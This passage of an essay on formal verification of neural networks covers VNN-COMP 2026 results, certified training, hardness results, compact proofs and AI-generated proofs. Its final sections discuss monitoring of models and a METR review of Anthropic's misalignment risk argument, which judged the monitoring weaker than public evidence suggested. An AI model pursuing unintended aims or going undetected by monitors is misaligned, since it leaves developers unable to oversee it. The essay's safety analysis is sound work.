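The new projects are in a field where specifications are much easier to write. Engineers can state precisely that a program never reads outside its memory, or that a connection accepts only messages signed with the right key. This is close to Dickson's recommendation to keep verifying code but not to expect guarantees about its effects in the world. ARIA attributed its change of course to the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks, not to the difficulty of writing specifications for physical systems. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to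 energy, transport and medical devices.

Ammann also expects better proof tools to make specifications more important. If AI agents can find proofs and a small trusted program can check them, people no longer have to trust whoever wrote the proof. They still have to trust the specification and the assumptions, so the programme is funding ways for people to examine these, such as using AI to look for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Such tools could help someone improve a draft specification for a power grid, but for a pedestrian detector they would first need a draft to work from.

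### Ordinary specifications can be wrong too

The specifications of conventional software are less reliable than this debate can make them look. Rushby concluded in 2011, from incident reports and anecdotal evidence, that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The 737 MAX crashes later fitted this pattern.

An earlier accident, at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, shows how a reasonable requirement can be wrong. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain, and its systems delayed reverse thrust until they detected enough weight on both main landing gears. The designers had set this condition because reverse thrust in the air can be disastrous. But they had used weight on the wheels to judge whether the aircraft was on the ground, and it touched down on one side first. It ran off the runway into an embankment, and two of the 70 people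 on board died.

Rushby distinguishes correctness, which is relative to the requirements people wrote, from perfection, which is relative to the requirements they should have written. Proof can establish only correctness. Rushby therefore suggests using formal methods to check whether the requirements have the safety properties the aircraft needs. Another suggestion is to have monitors check those properties in flight. Either could help with a system that contains a learned function, provided someone can state the properties for the system as a whole.

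Learned functions differ from conventional software in how people can find and correct a mistake, though both can lack a perfect specification. At Warsaw, investigators could trace the fault to a definite rule, and engineers could then change that rule and check the new version against every other landing they could think of. If a detector misses a crouching child, no written rule is at fault. Its developers can add pictures of crouching children and retrain it, but they can't tell from the new weights whether it has learned to recognise crouching people or only those particular pictures.

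## How far does proof scale, and what does restriction cost?

Even when engineers have a specification, they need to prove that the model meets it, and the restrictions that make the proof possible mustn't ruin the model. SPARK met both conditions for conventional software, because GNATprove could check a large program one subprogram at a time, and programmers who gave up some convenient features could still write the program they wanted. Neither advantage carries over easily to learned models.

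### What network verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, is the best guide to current tools. Its regular track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives some of its results.

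| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | Convolutional | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | Convolutional | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | Convolutional | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
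| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional, mostly with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | Transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The ACAS Xu problems use the ten properties from 2017, some of which took Reluplex hours or days to check. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often takes about two seconds. The component-life problems cover robustness, monotonicity and expected output ranges. All the image problems in the table concern local robustness.

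The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends on the type of layer and on the number of unstable neurons, which are active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons. The new network computes the same function, but its properties are harder to prove.

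Large networks can be verified mainly because the properties are narrow. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. A benchmark that requires proofs over a control system's entire state space uses much smaller networks, with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark avoids using pixels as inputs by attaching an image generator to the front of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 of its problems, but the proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce.

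The 94% includes problems solved by finding a counterexample, so it isn't the chance that a tool could prove a new network safe. For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties. The choice of problems also affects the rates. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed several of the benchmarks, removed CIFAR-100 images that a simpler method could verify, so the remaining ones were harder than average.

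Tools also produce incorrect results. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than any other. This perfect score needs confirmation, because the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's results elsewhere as incorrect. Even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

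### Certified training and its price

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the error on each example. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's outputs for every image within a small distance of the example, much as a verifier would, and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow. Loose bounds can allow a much larger error than any of those images would cause, so current methods balance this worst case against the error on the worst image that a quick search can find.

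Two measures of accuracy show what is lost through restriction. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved that no permitted change to the pixels alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues report both for recent networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The proof tool, α,β-CROWN, could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

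| Permitted change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Image classifiers without this restriction have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years. Networks built to guarantee that changes of up to two brightness levels out of 255 won't affect the classification are more than 11 percentage points less accurate, and the guarantee holds for only about two-thirds of images. When the guarantee is extended to changes of up to eight levels, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images.

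Better provers would recover little of this. Even if every undecided image turned out to be robust, the standard network's certified accuracy would rise only to 72.6% for the smaller change and 36.8% for the larger one. No prover could certify the remaining images, because the network either gives the wrong answer or has a counterexample for each of them.

The wide network for the smaller change is more accurate than the standard one and might be more robust too, with a certified accuracy of up to 74.6% if all its undecided images are robust. But α,β-CROWN could prove less about it, so a developer who needs proofs today would choose the less accurate standard network. Across these four networks and two others, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, after using about 35 days of computing.

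SPARK's restrictions cause no comparable loss. Rewriting a program without pointers takes effort, but the new program can give exactly the same answers as the old one. Restricted learned models may also lose much less accuracy outside image classification. The helicopter weight estimator's developers replaced its activation functions with clamps, and its average error on the test data was still well within the required 3%.

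### Why checking can become so hard

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted input makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a method that solves them all in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the argument and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

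The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 if none is. The network computes "not a" as 1 − a. The results of m clauses add up to m only when all the clauses hold. Extra neurons rule out inputs that don't stand for true or false. A tool that could always determine whether the network's output can reach m could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

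Limiting the number of ReLU neurons removes the difficulty, because it limits how many patterns of active and inactive neurons a tool may have to try. Sälzer and Lange show that the difficulty arises even with one hidden layer, so limiting the number of layers doesn't remove it.

Limiting the number of inputs also helps. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, explain that a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most roughly n^(h × d) linear pieces. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so its bound is roughly 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. The true number may be far smaller, but a sixth input would multiply the bound by about 16 billion. This gives some theoretical support to Cofer's proposal to allow only networks with few inputs at Level A.

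Froese and colleagues also showed that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the fastest possible method in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. It was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, and OpenAI published its own refutation. The lower bounds are therefore no longer supported, and a much faster way to check networks might exist.

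The NP-completeness result still stands because it didn't depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithms don't help existing tools. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still in theory. They process a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and a step called attention lets each position use information from the others. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a whole sequence and accept or reject it. They asked whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. Even this basic question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every transformer.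 The table shows which restrictions help.

| Model | Restriction | Difficulty of an exact check |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | None, or one hidden layer | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | Fixed limit on ReLU neurons | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Fixed numbers of layers and inputs | Polynomial time, but the power grows with both |
| Transformer encoder | None | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Limit on input length | Decidable, but NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written |
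| Transformer encoder | Numbers with a fixed number of bits | Decidable, but provably not in polynomial time |

Real transformers have limited input lengths and store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so an exact check is possible in principle. The obvious method is to try every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that no method can make such checks tractable for all fixed-precision transformers. They attribute the difficulty to how much a small transformer can express. Some would need a doubly exponentially larger description as a finite automaton, a simple machine that is easy to analyze.

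All these results concern the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every one. Tools can also give up completeness, meaning they will sometimes fail to prove a true property. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that leading verifiers usually do this to handle large networks.

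Undecidability is another problem that transformers share with ordinary software. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) points out that program correctness is undecidable for any useful programming language. SPARK's users manage because they can rewrite a loop or add an invariant after a proof fails, then try again. An engineer whose proof about a network fails has no line of code to rewrite, and usually has to retrain the network or settle for a weaker property.

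### Why a network doesn't divide into parts with contracts

SPARK's proofs scale because engineers verify a program in parts, a method known as assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the simplest version. Engineers prove that one component has the required property under some assumption, and then that another component guarantees that assumption. The main challenge is finding suitable assumptions. In conventional software, many of these assumptions come from the design, because a programmer who writes a procedure has some idea of what it needs and what it should deliver.

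Training doesn't produce such a design. It adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error in the final output, and nobody specifies what a particular neuron should compute. Later layers can come to depend on accidental details of what earlier layers compute.

An engineer can still cut a network between two layers and write a condition on the values passing between them. The simplest condition is a range for each neuron, but ranges leave out the relations between neurons, which is why they doubled the bound in the earlier two-neuron example. If every cut in a deep network doubled the bounds, ten cuts would make them about a thousand times too wide. A condition that recorded every relation among several hundred neurons would avoid this, but it could be as complicated as the layers it was meant to summarise.

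Engineers would also have to check every such internal condition again after retraining, because retraining can change every weight in a network. A SPARK contract, by contrast, can stay the same when the code behind it is rewritten.

Perhaps some networks contain usable parts that nobody has identified. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that verification research hasn't focused on whether a model can be split into modules that preserve its meaning. It proposes testing this near the boundaries where a classifier's answer changes.

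Contracts work better for a whole network than for its parts. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts with a safety property of the whole system and derives a specification for the network from it. A network verifier checks that specification, and a theorem prover handles the rest of the system. The requirement that the car detect a pedestrian at 58 metres would be the network's contract, if someone could state it in terms of pixels. But the verifier still has to check the whole network at once.

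### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights how it produces its answers. If they succeed, they may recover the kind of structure a programmer would have designed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether this understanding makes proofs shorter.

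"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Each model had one attention layer and none of the other processing layers that language models normally have. The paper uses 102 proof strategies and compares the length of each proof with the tightness of its bound.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs and gives the exact accuracy. With ten numbers, it would take more than 10¹⁸ runs. A shorter proof needs an explanation of how the model works. Here, roughly, attention picks out the largest number and another step copies it to the output. If the weights show that larger numbers receive more attention, the proof can group many inputs together and check only the least favourable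 combination in each group.

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. An explanation never fits the weights perfectly, and a sound proof has to allow for the worst effect the unexplained remainder could have. These worst cases add up across steps, even if the remainders largely cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues call them "structureless errors" and identify them as a key obstacle. When explanations were more faithful, shortening the proof loosened the bound less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since a good one should lead to an efficient proof with a tight bound.

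This is the closest learned models have come to SPARK's way of working, but the task was a toy one. Even on that task, the team couldn't significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying the number to the output. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which might scale better but would no longer be proofs in SPARK's sense.

Larger models are much harder to explain. In an *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is more tractable. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.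 A partial explanation can be useful for monitoring, but in a compact proof, whatever it leaves unexplained loosens the bound.

### When AI writes the proofs

Proof used to require a lot of skilled labour. Huang and colleagues list about 31 person-years of work for seL4, an operating-system kernel with more than 10,000 lines of C, though several other projects needed far less. If AI can do this work cheaply, the argument that proof costs too much weakens.

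There is strong evidence that language models can write programs and prove them correct. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs of correctness. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which like SPARK relies on automatic solvers. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where proofs usually have to spell out more of the steps. The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* do similar work in SPARK.

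AI has also completed much larger proofs. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also has a version in Lean.

AI is improving network verifiers too. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a verifier called vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 problems with no incorrect results in the regular track.

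These advances help most with conventional code. People can write specifications for inference software, monitors and backup controllers, and easier proofs could make SPARK's Gold and Platinum levels practical for more of them. Agents could also repair proofs after each change, work that has been one of the obstacles to wider use. For learned models, agents might find better ways to divide a verification problem, or the explanations that compact proofs need.

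Cheaper labour can't make a false property true, however. The standard network's robustness property is false for at least 27% of the CIFAR-10 test images, even for the smaller change, so no proof exists for them. Cheaper labour also doesn't supply a missing specification. Every vericoding task began with a formal specification, and mathematicians had stated the classification theorem before any agent tried to formalise its proof.

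### General-purpose language models

Language models such as Claude and GPT do not meet any of the sets of restrictions described so far. They run for a variable number of steps on hardware whose execution time is hard to bound, and they have far too many possible inputs for exhaustive proof. No simple monitor can recognise every harmful answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes, and people use them for almost anything. Engineers could verify parts of the inference code, but that wouldn't show whether an answer was safe.

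Research on proving properties of language models is at an early stage. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few works on verifying transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested its method on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. For very small changes to the values inside the model, the method certified 47.9% of one type of query about attention in the second layer, compared with 0.2% for a standard method. These results cover one step of the model's calculation, not the text it produces.

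VNN-COMP's text benchmark concerns chatbots that need to recognise certain questions, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, however people phrase them. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then sorts. The verifiers check only the classifier, not the language model. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, 662 of them by finding a counterexample. Such a classifier could filter the inputs to a larger system, but a proof about it doesn't show that the 30 numbers represent what a sentence means.

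For the most capable models, developers offer a broader argument based on tests, monitoring and the limits of what the models can do. Anthropic argued in its risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

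METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. The case for assigning a function to Level D similarly depends on how little harm a failure could do, not on evidence that the function works. This kind of argument is a reasonable basis for accepting a system, but it weakens as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples omitted from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.
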